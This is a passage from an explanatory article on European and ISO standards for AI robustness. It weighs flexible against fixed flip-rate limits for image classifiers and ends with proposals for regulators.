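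Those supporting standards matter because "appropriate" is vague. Once the Commission lists a harmonized standard, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. ISO/IEC 24029-2 doesn't get this status automatically, although ISO prepared it with the European committee on AI standards. Without a listed standard, a developer can still use the ISO methods as evidence, but has to argue that they are sufficient.

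*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union (2026)* describes how such an argument could work. The developer identifies each hazard and chooses tests for it. One document links every claim to evidence and states the remaining risk. A rule written in advance determines which changes require a new evaluation. For the example classifier, the rule might require a new flip-rate test whenever the decoder, the camera or the number format changes. Retesting, which the ISO draft recommends, would then be a commitment that an assessor can check.

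### Are flexible limits sensible or empty?

The case for flexible limits is that the harm from a flip varies too widely for one number to suit every use. Flip rates also depend on the images, so a universal limit would need a universal set of test images, and few real products process images like those. EASA argues more generally that the amount of evidence should match the risk and how much people rely on the system. If someone independently checks every output of an AI tool, the tool may not need formal approval.

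The opposing argument is that a requirement has little content if the developer chooses every part of it. Under the ISO draft, the developer chooses the perturbations, their strengths, the test images and the limit. One company could set a limit of 0.01% and another a limit of 25%, and both could call their classifiers robust under the same standard. A customer who sees only the word "robust" couldn't tell the two products apart. The second company would only have to justify its limit, and the draft doesn't name anyone who has to approve the justification.

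Which argument is stronger depends mainly on who decides how much harm is tolerable. In aviation, safety rules already restrict how often failures of a given severity may occur. A developer can work backward from those rules to a limit on the flip rate, as in the runway example in the previous section, and an assessor can check each step. The limit is flexible, but the developer can't choose it freely. Many other products have no such rules, so a developer's limit may reflect only what the classifier happened to achieve.

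Regulators could close much of this gap without setting a single limit for every use. They could require developers to fix the limit before the final test and to publish it with the flip rate and the test conditions. For closely similar uses, such as reading license plates for fines, they could also prescribe shared test images and a shared limit. Classifiers offered for the same use would then face the same test, though the 2% classifier might still pass for one use and fail for another.
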